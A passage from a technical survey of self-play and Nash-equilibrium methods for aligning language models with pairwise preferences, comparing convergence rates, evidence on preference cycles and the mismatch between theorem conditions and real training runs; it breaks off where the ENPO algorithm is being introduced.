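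This game is not a preference game, and a preference game with only two answers cannot cycle. But near-ties cause a similar slowdown. If $b$ beats $a$ by one percentage point instead of 40 in the three-answer game, the equilibrium gives $c$ a probability of only 1.4%. Near that equilibrium, OMWU at $\eta=1$ needs about 1,400 steps instead of 50 to cut the KL tenfold.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, study games with a unique, full-support equilibrium and two separate learners. They prove a linear rate whose exponent shrinks exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, and a lower bound with the same dependence. The burn-in is the most likely explanation for the apparent conflict with the polynomial constants of Chen and colleagues. Near the edge, one step may reduce the KL by an exponentially small amount. A single rate that holds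 from the start must account for these steps, while a theorem with a burn-in can exclude them. Near the equilibrium, the linear approximation gives a polynomial dependence.

They also consider the best policy reached during training, which is close to what developers select using a validation test. In games with two options per player, its duality gap falls at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ with no game-dependent constant, but its KL has no such guarantee.

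Cai, Luo and colleagues avoid the negative result by having players use the running average of OMWU's policies at every step. Because payoffs are linear, the players can work out the scores OMWU would have received. The gap of the policy in use is then of order $\log n/T$ at every step, in every game. For a language model this brings back the original problem, since each policy is a mixture of all the OMWU policies so far.

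### The rates compared

The table gives the number of exact updates, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. "Nested" means the method defines each update as the minimum of an inner loss.

| method | policy covered | game | updates to reach a gap of $\delta$ | update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWU | average | original | $1/\delta^2$ | single step |
| SPPO | average | original | $1/\delta^2$ | nested |
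| ONPO | average | original | $1/\delta$ | nested |
| OMWU | last | original, full support | $\log(1/\delta)$ after burn-in | single step |
| Nash-MD | last | regularised | sublinear | nested |
| INPO | last | regularised | $\log(1/\delta)$ | nested |
| EGPO | last | regularised | $\log(1/\delta)$ | single step |
| EGPO, $\tau$ tied to $\delta$ | last | original | $n/\delta$ | single step |
| MPO, exact | last | original | $1/\delta^2$ changes of reference | nested |
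| COMAL | last | original | converges, no rate | nested |

Published versions of this table disagree in several places. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list ONPO as average-iterate only. That was correct for the February 2025 preprint, which warned that the last policy might not converge. The conference version added a theorem, taken directly from Wei and colleagues, that gives a linear last-iterate rate when the equilibrium is unique and $\eta\le\tfrac18$. ONPO and OMWU are the same update when computed exactly, so every theorem about one applies to the other, and their rows differ only in how a trainer carries out the step.

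*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a last-iterate rate of $1/T$ for INPO, and Zhou and colleagues repeat this rate. Liu and colleagues later proved the linear rate for the same update. Zhou and colleagues also found that regularised MWU kept pace with EGPO at larger penalties, which they thought surprising for a method with only an average-iterate guarantee. Regularised MWU is the same update as INPO, so the linear rate explains their result.

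The literature reports two rates for Nash-MD. With a constant step size it converges linearly, but to a point slightly away from the regularised equilibrium, and with a decreasing step size its rate is about $1/T$. For MPO, Chen and colleagues report $1/\delta^2$ updates, which is the rate in the MPO paper's appendix, counted in changes of the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues follow the paper's main theorem, which gives no rate.

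Both tables give EGPO $1/\delta$ updates in the original game, but the largest permitted step size is about $1/(2n)$, so the count also depends on the number of answers, $n$. This dependence probably comes from the analysis, since Cai, Luo and colleagues credit earlier work on noise-free regularised methods with about $1/\delta$ steps. Their more basic objection is that the trainer has to choose the penalty in advance for a particular target, and the policy stops improving once it reaches that target. Letting the penalty shrink during training removes this limit but slows the proven rate to about $T^{-1/4}$.

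Two results from 2026 do not change the table. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that OMWU, also called Optimistic Hedge, has bounded regret however long it runs, in games with any number of players whose payoffs need not sum to a constant. Preference games have two players and constant-sum payoffs, and the $1/T$ average rate was already known for them.

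Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, extend optimistic updates to multi-turn conversations. Each player tries to win across all the turns, so an answer's value depends on where it leads the conversation as well as on the comparison itself. Their method, OMPO, needs on the order of $1/\delta$ policy updates to reach a gap of $\delta$. This matches ONPO's rate, presumably also for the average, in a broader setting.

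### The matrix-game experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on random preference matrices, with ten answers for policies stored as tables and a hundred for a small neural network. They built most matrices to have at least one full-support equilibrium, because random ten-answer games have none. They tuned each method on 100 sampled games, and the regularised methods used a penalty of 0.001.

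With tabular policies, OMWU's duality gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale in every game, down to the plotting limit of $10^{-6}$. With the neural network, the gap was noisier, but OMWU still did better than the other methods. The regularised methods levelled off at a gap set by the penalty. By the bias bound $2\tau D$, that gap is below 0.005 for ten answers and a uniform reference, so the best opponent would win less than 50.3% of the time. The difference confirms the theory but would be too small to see in a comparison of language models.

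The nested methods, SPPO, MPO and ONPO, failed to converge with at most ten inner gradient steps and took 3 to 10 times longer to run than the others. ONPO's exact update is OMWU, so its failure comes from solving the inner problem inexactly. Chen and colleagues suggest that ten steps were too few, but the inner learning rate looks like a bigger problem. They searched rates only up to 0.1 and chose 0.01 for ONPO. For a nearly uniform tabular policy over ten answers, gradient descent on ONPO's loss reaches the minimum in one step at a rate of about 2.5. Ten steps cover a third of the distance at 0.1 and only 4% at 0.01. With the right rate, the nested and single-step versions would nearly coincide in this setting.

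The experiments with OMWU did not meet the conditions of its theorem. The learning rate chosen for tables was 9, which corresponds to $\eta=3.6$ by the conversion above, whereas the theorem requires $\eta<1$ when $L=\tfrac12$. For the neural network, the learning rate chosen by the search was 100, the top of its range. OMWU can still converge with steps larger than the theorem allows. In the three-answer game, the theorem covers step sizes only up to $\eta=1.25$, but the linear approximation predicts convergence near the equilibrium up to about 2.8. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to run OMWU on a language model.

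## How often preferences cycle, and what the guarantees add when they do not

In some games, the final policy of plain MWU circles the equilibrium, and last-iterate methods all fix this. When one answer beats every other more than half the time, the final policy of plain MWU converges without them.

### When one answer beats all the others

Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner. Call it $b$, let $m>0$ be the smallest margin above one half by which it beats any other answer, and let $p_t$ be the probability that $\pi^t$ gives it. Since $b$ ties with itself and beats everything else,

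$$w_t(b) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + m\,(1-p_t).$$

If an answer $b$ beats every other answer, it also beats every policy except the one that always answers $b$, so that policy is the only equilibrium. Comparisons among the other answers don't affect this. A preference model can therefore misjudge every margin and still have the right equilibrium, as long as it predicts that $b$ beats every other answer. Conversely, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that in games without exact ties, every equilibrium mixes several answers if no answer beats all the others.

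To show that MWU gets there, put "always answer $b$" into equation (1). The KL divergence is then $-\log p_t$, and

$$\log p_{t+1} - \log p_t = \eta\,w_t(b) - \log Z_t.$$

Hoeffding's bound on $Z_t$ is too crude for this purpose, because it doesn't shrink as $p_t$ approaches one. A bound through the variance does. Let $L$ again be the largest margin in any comparison. The win rate of $b$ lies within $L(1-p_t)$ of one half and the others lie within $L$, so their variance under $\pi^t$ is at most $\tfrac54L^2(1-p_t)$. If $\eta L\le1$, the inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ gives $\log Z_t\le\eta/2+\tfrac54\eta^2L^2(1-p_t)$, and therefore

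$$\log p_{t+1}-\log p_t \;\ge\; \eta\,(1-p_t)\Big(m-\tfrac54\,\eta L^2\Big). \tag{7}$$

For $\eta<4m/(5L^2)$, the probability $p_t$ of $b$ rises at every step $t$. It cannot level off below one, because each increase would then stay above a fixed positive amount and $p_t$ would eventually pass that level. The final policy therefore converges to the equilibrium, and its duality gap is at most $1-p_t$.

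Convergence is even linear. Late in training, each step multiplies another answer's odds against $b$ by about $e^{-\eta m}$ or less. If $b$ beats every other answer 70% of the time, their combined share falls tenfold about every 12 steps at $\eta=1$.

A last-iterate method with a fixed reference does worse than MWU in this case. With two answers, a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium from Equation (2) gives $b$ a probability of 88%. INPO and EGPO converge to that equilibrium, while MWU converges to 100%. An optimistic update does not help at the start either, when progress is slow and $b$ may still be very rare.

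Cycles among the weaker answers don't change this. Liu, Long and colleagues give a game in which three answers beat each other in a cycle, 51%, 51% and 54% of the time, and a fourth beats all three, 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The proof covers any step size below 5 in that game. They also show that, without ties, the answers split into ranked groups in exactly one way. Each group is a single answer or a cycle, and every answer beats all those in lower groups. The equilibrium uses only the top group, which voting theorists call the Smith set. Last-iterate methods therefore have a distinctive advantage only on prompts where the best answers form a cycle.

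### Cycles in people's choices

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Each candidate ranked first on one of intelligence, looks and wealth, second on another and last on the third. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle. The group's majority choices also formed a cycle, with $x$ preferred to $y$ by 39 to 23, $y$ to $z$ by 57 to 5, and $z$ to $x$ by 33 to 29.

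Self-play papers, including that of Wu and colleagues, usually cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. He offered people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. They tended to take the larger prize when two gambles were close, but the better chance when they were far apart, which produces a cycle. He ran the main experiment on eight people, chosen from 18 because they showed this tendency in a first session. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. These experiments show that cycles can occur when options trade off several qualities, but the options were designed to produce cycles, so the results are weak evidence of how often preferences among chatbot answers cycle.

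May's group also shows that a cycle can be nearly harmless. By the rule for three answers, its equilibrium is 72% $x$, 6% $y$ and 22% $z$. If a policy always answers $x$, $z$ is the only answer preferred to it, and $z$ wins 53% of the time, so the policy's gap is 0.06. In any three-way cycle, the best single answer has a gap of twice the weakest margin. A last-iterate method therefore has very little to gain when one pair in the cycle is nearly tied.

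Pooling the rankings of people who are each consistent can produce a cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and Liu, Long and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among these rankings give a cyclic majority. They also consider a fixed panel of at least three people who rank $n$ answers at random. As $n$ grows, the probability of some cycle approaches one exponentially fast, and the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for three people and nearly as $1/n$ for a large panel.

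Their result depends on the panel being small, so it is less decisive for language models than the enormous number of possible answers suggests. In their main model each person builds a ranking by picking answers one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights $\lambda_i$. Across the whole population, the share who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ is then $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores $\log\lambda_i$, which has no cycles. The cycles come from counting the votes of a few people drawn from that population. The preference game uses the probability that a random person prefers an answer, so under these assumptions it is the easy case, apart from exact ties. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises the theorem as if cycles became certain as the pool of annotators grows, but in the theorem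 it is the number of answers that grows.

The weights must also lie between fixed bounds, so no answer can be far worse than the rest. This assumption is false for the full set of strings a model could produce, though it may be reasonable for the handful of good ones. Real populations need not follow this model either, and the way to find out is to count how often their preferences cycle.

### Cycles in judges and preference models

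Counting cycles requires three answers to the same prompt and a judgement on each of the three pairs. Many human preference datasets hold only two answers per prompt, and nobody seems to have published a cycle rate for human judgements of chatbot answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which introduced a general preference model, uses cyclic data in sets of 216 to 363 instances. These artificial cycles come from a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, with each pair in a cycle compared on a different quality.

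Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often preferences cycle when language models act as judges. They compared answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts within four groups of three models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

| how close the three models are | cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
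|---|---|---|
| clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| clear gap, then two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| two close, then clear gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| all three close | 8.4% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle among three answers 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that, so most of its cycles probably occur because it can't tell the answers apart. The stronger judge produces cycles more often when the models are closely matched, which also suggests that near-ties cause them. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, accounts for some of the remaining cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

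We can roughly estimate how much last-iterate methods could still improve a policy. If 8.4% of prompts have a cycle among the best answers, and a policy has a gap of 0.28 on each of them, as the starting policy does in the three-answer game, then the best opponent gains 14 points on those prompts and about 1.2 points overall. This estimate could be too low, because a trained model can choose from far more than three answers and larger sets have more chances to cycle. It could also be too high, because some of the measured cycles lie below a better answer and many probably have a weak link.

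Other studies report intransitivity in a looser sense. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every combination of model and dataset in the study showed statistically significant violations ($p<0.01$). However, preferences can violate this condition without cycling. If $a$ beats $b$ 80% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 80% and $a$ beats $c$ 60%, the condition fails, and so does Bradley-Terry, which would predict 94% for the last pair. But $a$ still beats both of the others, so MWU converges to it. The study is therefore good evidence against scalar reward models, but it is not evidence that preferences cycle.

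*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the pairwise preferences of language models as often intransitive and cites a study that counted circular triads in passage ranking. Researchers who build judges mostly treat intransitivity as a defect. *ELSPR* (2025), for example, proposes a method for removing non-transitive preferences from a judge's training data. If they are right, a policy that reaches the exact equilibrium of the game defined by such a judge's preferences has learned to balance the judge's mistakes against each other.

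### Does a more accurate pairwise model imply cycles?

Indirect evidence of cycles comes from comparing scalar reward models with pairwise models, which take both answers as input. Wu and colleagues motivate their method partly with Munos and colleagues' finding that a network that predicts the preference directly is more accurate than one built on Bradley-Terry. But a pairwise model can compare the two answers directly, while a scalar model has to score each alone, so the pairwise model could be more accurate even if preferences never cycled.

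Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, offer a tighter comparison because their models all evaluate one answer at a time. The general preference model gives each answer a vector instead of a score and computes the preference from the two vectors. Their hybrid adds an ordinary score. They trained all three types on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick a correct answer from four.

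| base model | Bradley-Terry | general, 2 dimensions | general, 4 dimensions | hybrid, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

The general model alone does not consistently outperform Bradley-Terry. The hybrid's lead of 0.85 points on the larger model is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, about 1.2 points for a benchmark of this size, though part of that error cancels when two models answer the same prompts. Removing parts of the larger hybrid raised its accuracy by up to 0.6 points instead of lowering it. The benchmark also cannot measure any benefit from representing cycles among the best answers, because its correct answers beat the incorrect ones by construction. Huang and colleagues' theory requires the "cyclic" vectors to average to zero, but they found that the vectors do not,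 and they concede that this part of the model may be picking up ordinary quality differences. At most, these results support describing the hybrid as a flexible model with a small and uncertain advantage.

In the two-dimensional general model, each answer is a direction in a plane and beats the answers within half a turn on one side of it. The members of a cycle surround the centre, so no half-plane contains them all and no answer can beat them all. The model therefore can't represent a Condorcet winner above a cycle. It must misrepresent one or the other, and a self-play method using it would then converge to the equilibrium of the wrong game. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles still can't be represented together with a winner. The hybrid model avoids the problem by giving the winner a high enough score.

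### The equilibrium as a target

The most developed argument for the equilibrium comes from voting theory. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is the same as the maximal lottery, a randomised voting rule from the 1960s. The rule selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and adding near-copies of an option does not distort the result. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward instead behaves like the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate against all the others.

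An experiment on Gemma 2 2B compared RLHF with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, using synthetic preferences between colours. Two people in five rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the others 60% of the time, but red has a higher average win rate because it always beats green. RLHF trained the model to answer red almost always, while SPO trained it to answer blue. When green, which nobody ranks first, was removed, RLHF also trained the model to answer blue.

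This advantage doesn't depend on last-iterate theory, since blue is a Condorcet winner, and it doesn't strictly need a game either. Under MWU, blue always gains on green, and it gains on red as soon as green's share falls below 20%. Iterative DPO fits scores that rank the answers in the same order as their win rates against the current policy, so with exact fits it ends at blue too. RLHF fails here because its reward model keeps averaging over comparisons with green after the policy has stopped producing green, a problem that fresh comparisons fix.

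When preferences among three colours formed a symmetric cycle, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. Even in this case, the last policy of exact multiplicative weights update (MWU) would eventually drift away from one third each, but the drift is slow if the initial policy is close to uniform and the steps are small.

Critics of the equilibrium disagree about what an aligned model should do when people's preferences conflict. Some would defend Borda's answer, red, which is nobody's last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda favours consensus options, but lists among its weaknesses that similar options can change the winner. This matters for language models, which can phrase one answer in thousands of ways.

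If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always gives that answer. Liu, Long and colleagues argue that the equilibrium preserves minority views because it mixes answers when no answer beats all the rest, but the proportions in the mix don't follow the population's opinions. In the three-answer game, if $b$'s win rate against $a$ drops from 90% to 60%, the equilibrium moves from $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ to $(1/2, 3/8, 1/8)$, so $b$ becomes more common after losing support.

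Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask whether a different payoff could fix this. They allow the payoff to be any smooth function of the pairwise preference and require the game's unique equilibrium to match a target policy, such as one that gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ under Bradley-Terry. They prove that no such function works in general, assuming that the payoff cannot depend on the number of possible answers. A payoff that uses this number can work, but for a language model the number is huge and unknown. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference gives exactly this proportional policy, so a penalised objective can match preferences even when a game without the penalty cannot.

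Shi and colleagues find that the equilibrium is much more robust at excluding bad answers. It stays within the top group for a wide range of payoffs, provided the two players' roles are symmetric. Several preference models in use, including those that Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained against, don't guarantee this symmetry, because their predicted probabilities that $y$ beats $y'$ and that $y'$ beats $y$ need not sum to one. Averaging the predictions for the two orders restores the symmetry.

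Methods that learn from pairs also cannot distinguish a polarised population from a merely varied one. If half of a population ranks three answers $a, b, c$ and the other half ranks them $c, b, a$, every pair ties, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers.

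Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, similarly object that the average payoff does not distinguish an answer that some people love and others hate from one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace it with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and prove that self-play still finds a unique equilibrium when a KL penalty is present. In their experiments, the resulting policies scored better on safety without a significant loss in win rate. However, the version they analyse in most detail applies the measure only to variation in the opponent's answers and still averages over people within each preference probability. Protecting a minority of annotators requires the more general form of their objective, which also applies the measure across groups.

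## Conditions of the theorems and conditions of a training run

Every convergence guarantee has conditions, such as enough rounds, a small enough step size, an equilibrium of a particular form, exact updates and known win rates. Three groups have published enough of their settings to check these conditions. Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues, in the first version of the COMAL paper, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 rounds of about 10,000 prompts. Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, using INPO and their own method, DENPO.

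### Number of rounds

The MWU regret bound limits a fixed rival's win rate against the average policy. If the rival's KL from the starting policy is $K$, its win rate after $T$ rounds is at most $K/(\eta T)+\eta/8$ above one half, or $\sqrt{K/2T}$ with the best choice of $\eta$. For a rival that always gives the same answer, $K$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives that answer. If that answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 78%, $K$ is about 50 nats.

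With $K=50$ and three rounds, the bound on the margin is 2.9. No margin can exceed 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound is still 0.77 after 42 rounds and drops below 0.5 only after 100. Guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds. The optimistic update has a better rate, but with $D=50$ its corrected bound of $4D/T$ still needs 2,000 rounds to reach that gap. Three rounds of MWU guarantee something only against answers that the starting model already gives more than 22% of the time, and few long chat answers are that likely.

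These are worst-case bounds, and a policy can do much better than its bound, but slack in the proof explains only part of the problem. An exact MWU step raises the log-probability of any answer by at most $\eta/2$, because the win rate is at most 1 and $\log Z_t$ is at least $\eta/2$. To make an answer 50 nats away likely within three rounds, $\eta$ must be at least 33. But once $\eta$ exceeds 4, the term $\eta/8$ alone is larger than any possible margin, so the bound is vacuous at the step sizes needed to change the model visibly in three rounds.

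The theorems also assume that every round updates the policy on every prompt. Wu and colleagues split their prompts into three portions and used one per round, so the judge evaluated answers to each prompt in only one round. The other two rounds could change the policy's answers to that prompt only through generalisation from other prompts. Liu and colleagues used six portions, so their 42 rounds made seven passes over the prompts.

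### Step size

Wu and colleagues' theorem sets $\eta$ to a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. With $K=50$ and three rounds, the best value is about 12, but the runs used 1000. The constant could be large enough to justify this. In the proof, it is the largest value of $-\log\pi$ that the starting model gives to any string, and it would have to be about 1,700 nats, which is plausible for the least likely string of a few hundred tokens.

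The proof fails at its next step, which uses an expansion that is accurate only for small $\eta$. The inequality before the expansion guarantees only that the average policy eventually wins at least a share $(1-e^{-\eta})/(2\eta)$ of its comparisons with any other policy. At $\eta=1000$ that share is 0.05%, whereas an equilibrium policy would win at least 50%.

Exact updates of this size might still work for the average of the policies. Each update would put almost all the probability on the answer with the highest total win rate so far. This is close to fictitious play, a procedure in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges in zero-sum games, though the known rates are slow. The last policy, however, would jump from one answer to another whenever preferences cycle.

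The mismatch is much larger for methods with a KL penalty. For small $\tau$, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires $\eta$ to be at most about $2\tau$, and Nan and colleagues set almost the same value in theirs.

| run | $\tau$ | largest $\eta$ in the theorem | $\eta$ used | excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO with a weak penalty, and the first 12 rounds of COMAL (Liu and colleagues) | 0.00067 | 0.0013 | 500 | 375,000 times |
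| INPO with a stronger penalty (Liu and colleagues) | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 100 | 15,000 times |
| INPO and DENPO, default (Nan and colleagues) | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 133 | 27,000 times |
| INPO and DENPO, largest step (Nan and colleagues) | 0.00063 | 0.00125 | 1,067 | 850,000 times |

The $\eta$ in the theorem is the same $\eta$ that sets the target in the INPO loss, so a difference in units does not explain the discrepancy. The target is for the winner's log-ratio to exceed the loser's by $\eta/2$, which is 250 nats when $1/\eta=0.002$. The version of the paper that Liu and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 keeps both the update and the bound on $\eta$.

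The bound is also restrictive when $\eta\tau=1/3$, the value Liu and colleagues fixed, because the condition then holds only if $\eta\le2/3$ and $\tau\ge0.5$. In the three-answer game, a penalty of 0.5 produced a policy that the best opponent beat 62% of the time.

Satisfying the theorem's condition at the penalty actually used would have left the model almost unchanged. With $\eta=0.0013$, an exact update changes the log-odds between two answers by at most 0.0013, and 42 rounds change the odds by less than 6%. The ICLR version adds a rate for this regime. If $\tau$ shrinks in proportion to the target gap $\delta$, a single regularised game reaches that gap after about $1/\delta^2$ updates, up to logarithmic factors and constants. The constants are large. With $D=50$ and a target of 0.1, $\tau$ has to be about 0.0005, and cutting the KL by a factor of $e$ takes about 4 million updates.

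Trainers use large values because the theory uses totals over whole answers. A target of 250 nats over a 500-token answer averages half a nat per token, which is large but not absurd. Over the same answer, the theorem's 0.0013 nats averages less than three millionths of a nat per token.

### Exact minimisation

An exact MWU update never gives an answer a probability above one, so the target log-ratio $\eta w_t(y)-\log Z_t$ is at most $-\log\pi^t(y)$. SPPO removes this bound when it replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. For example, if an answer has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 74%, then $-\log\pi^t(y)$ is about 150 nats. At $\eta=1000$, any estimated win rate above 65% sets a target above 150 nats, which the network could meet only with a probability greater than one. Targets for losing answers have no such limit, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely.

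Wu and colleagues trained only briefly in each round, keeping the checkpoint after one epoch, or about 310 gradient steps at a batch size of 64. Their learning-rate schedule covered 18 epochs, with warm-up taking the first 1.8. If the schedule restarted in every round, training stopped while the learning rate was still rising.

While the log-ratio $\ell(y)$ is far below its target $g(y)$, the gradient of the squared loss, $2(\ell-g)\nabla\ell$, is almost $-2g\,\nabla\ell$. Each answer is pushed with a nearly constant strength, proportional to how far its win rate is from one half, and the $\ell$ term, which should slow the policy down, contributes almost nothing. The step size $\eta$ then only scales the loss, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam largely cancel that scaling, so the learning rate and the number of gradient steps determine how far the policy moves.

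For a policy stored as a table, stopping early does not have the same effect as taking a smaller MWU step. The first gradient step on the SPPO loss changes an answer's unnormalised log-probability in proportion to its margin times its current probability, whereas MWU uses the margin alone. In the three-answer game at $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, MWU lowers this value almost three times as much for $a$ as for $b$, while the gradient step lowers it about equally for both. A rare answer that wins often therefore gains more slowly than it would under MWU. In a network, parameter sharing changes the update further, in ways the analysis does not cover.

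The results of Nan and colleagues suggest that the target still slows the fit when it is close enough. In their INPO runs with $\eta\tau=2/3$, the model finished above its starting scores on all four benchmarks with a target of 133 nats, and below them with a target of 533. This would be expected if the fit slows as it approaches a moderate target but never gets near an extreme one. So trainers cannot treat $\eta$ as irrelevant just because its value lies far outside the range the theorem covers.

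COMAL needs accuracy at two levels, because the reference should change only after the regularised game is nearly solved. Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs per round, about 1,000 gradient steps, and selected checkpoints by validation loss. They changed the reference after 12 rounds, when progress had stalled, and raised $1/\eta$ from 0.002 to 0.01 for stability. They appear to have changed the reference only once, whereas the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many changes. Inexact minimisation is also a problem in small problems, since the nested methods failed to converge on ten-answer games with ten inner steps.

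### Equilibria that use every answer

Two conditions in this literature are called full support, but they differ greatly in strength. One requires the starting policy or reference to give every answer some probability. A language model meets this condition automatically because its softmax layer never outputs an exact zero. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) make this assumption in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, which studies RLHF with safety constraints. They note that if a filter blocks some tokens, one can redefine the set of possible answers as those that remain.

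The other condition requires an equilibrium to give every answer some probability. As in the three-answer game, every answer with some probability in an equilibrium wins exactly half the time against it. For a chatbot, the condition therefore requires an empty reply, a reply in the wrong language and a page of random characters each to win half of their comparisons with the equilibrium policy. If an empty reply wins only 1% of them, no equilibrium gives it any probability, and that one string is enough to break the condition.

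Chen and colleagues call the assumption of a full-support equilibrium natural, and their proof relies on it heavily. Such an equilibrium scores exactly one half against every policy, so inequalities in the proof become equations. The equilibrium nearest to the starting policy in KL divergence then stays nearest throughout training, so OMWU must converge to it. From a uniform start, that is the most evenly spread equilibrium.

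| result | what the equilibrium must look like |
|---|---|
| MWU, SPPO and ONPO, average policy | no condition |
| MWU, last policy, small steps | one answer that beats all the others |
| INPO, EGPO and Nash-MD, last policy in the penalised game | no condition |
| MPO with exactly solved games | no condition |
| COMAL | uses every answer |
| OMWU, linear rate of Chen and colleagues | uses every answer |
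| OMWU, linear rate of Wei and colleagues | unique |
| OMWU, limit without a rate | no condition |

The condition therefore affects the two strongest results, which are convergence to the original equilibrium through a moving reference and a linear convergence rate without a penalty.

Even where the condition holds, the linear rate is of little use with many answers. If an equilibrium gives positive probability to $n$ answers, the smallest of these probabilities, $\varepsilon$, is at most $1/n$. The burn-in time of Chen and colleagues contains the factor $n^2/\varepsilon^6$, which is therefore at least $n^8$, or $10^8$ for ten answers and $10^{24}$ for a thousand.

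If a trainer removed from the game every answer that the equilibrium leaves out, the remaining answers would satisfy the condition, but removing exactly those answers would require already knowing the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. This removes most gibberish but not fluent answers with a factual mistake, which an equilibrium also excludes if they lose to it.

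### Samples in place of win rates

The exact updates use the win rate of every answer against the current policy. Wu and colleagues sample five answers and estimate each one's win rate against all five, counting its comparison with itself as a tie. They then train on the best and worst of the five.

Selecting the extremes biases the estimate, because the same comparisons pick the winner and measure its win rate. In the coin-toss model of preferences that Wu and colleagues use to justify their constant, every answer has a true win rate of about one half against the policy, but the best of five has an average estimated win rate of 76%. At $\eta=1000$, its target is about 258 nats when it should be zero. Wu and colleagues found that estimating win rates from two answers instead of five barely changed the final result. This fits a training procedure that stops so early that the size of the target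 matters less than its sign.

The pairwise loss of INPO avoids win-rate estimates, but no loss can use an answer that the model never produces. Nan and colleagues prove that this can be fatal. They construct a preference game in which INPO, sampling a fixed number $n$ of answers per round, keeps a duality gap above a constant for all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

$$4n(T+1)\;\le\;\delta\,e^{1/(4\tau)}.$$

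A game with two answers shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose $b$ always beats $a$. By equation (2), the regularised equilibrium gives $b$ odds of about $p\,e^{1/(2\tau)}$, where $p$ is its small probability under the reference. If $p=e^{-1/(4\tau)}$, the equilibrium puts almost all its probability on $b$, but a trainer has to draw about $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ answers from the reference to see $b$ once. Exact updates avoid this problem because they use the win rate of $b$ without having to sample it.

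A small penalty makes this worse, because the equilibrium can then rely on rarer answers. At $\tau=0.1$ the exponential is about 12. At 0.0025, the default value of Nan and colleagues, it is about $10^{43}$, whereas their INPO runs drew 480,000 answers in total. In the worst case, then, a penalty small enough to remove the bias also makes the equilibrium impossible to find by sampling. The worst case is one in which the good answer has nothing in common with the answers the model already gives. A language model can often reach a better answer through a series of slightly better ones, so the exponential probably overstates the difficulty for ordinary chat prompts.

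### Guarantees with exploration

Earlier finite-sample results each had a drawback. In 2024, Ye and colleagues avoided an exponential dependence on $1/\tau$, but their method must fit an explicit preference model and solve a minimax problem in every round. Later methods achieved regret that grows only as $\log T$, but most of them kept the exponential dependence, and the one exception that Nan and colleagues list assumes that preferences have a linear form.

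Nan and colleagues' own algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), needs neither a preference model nor a minimax solver. Each round has three parts:

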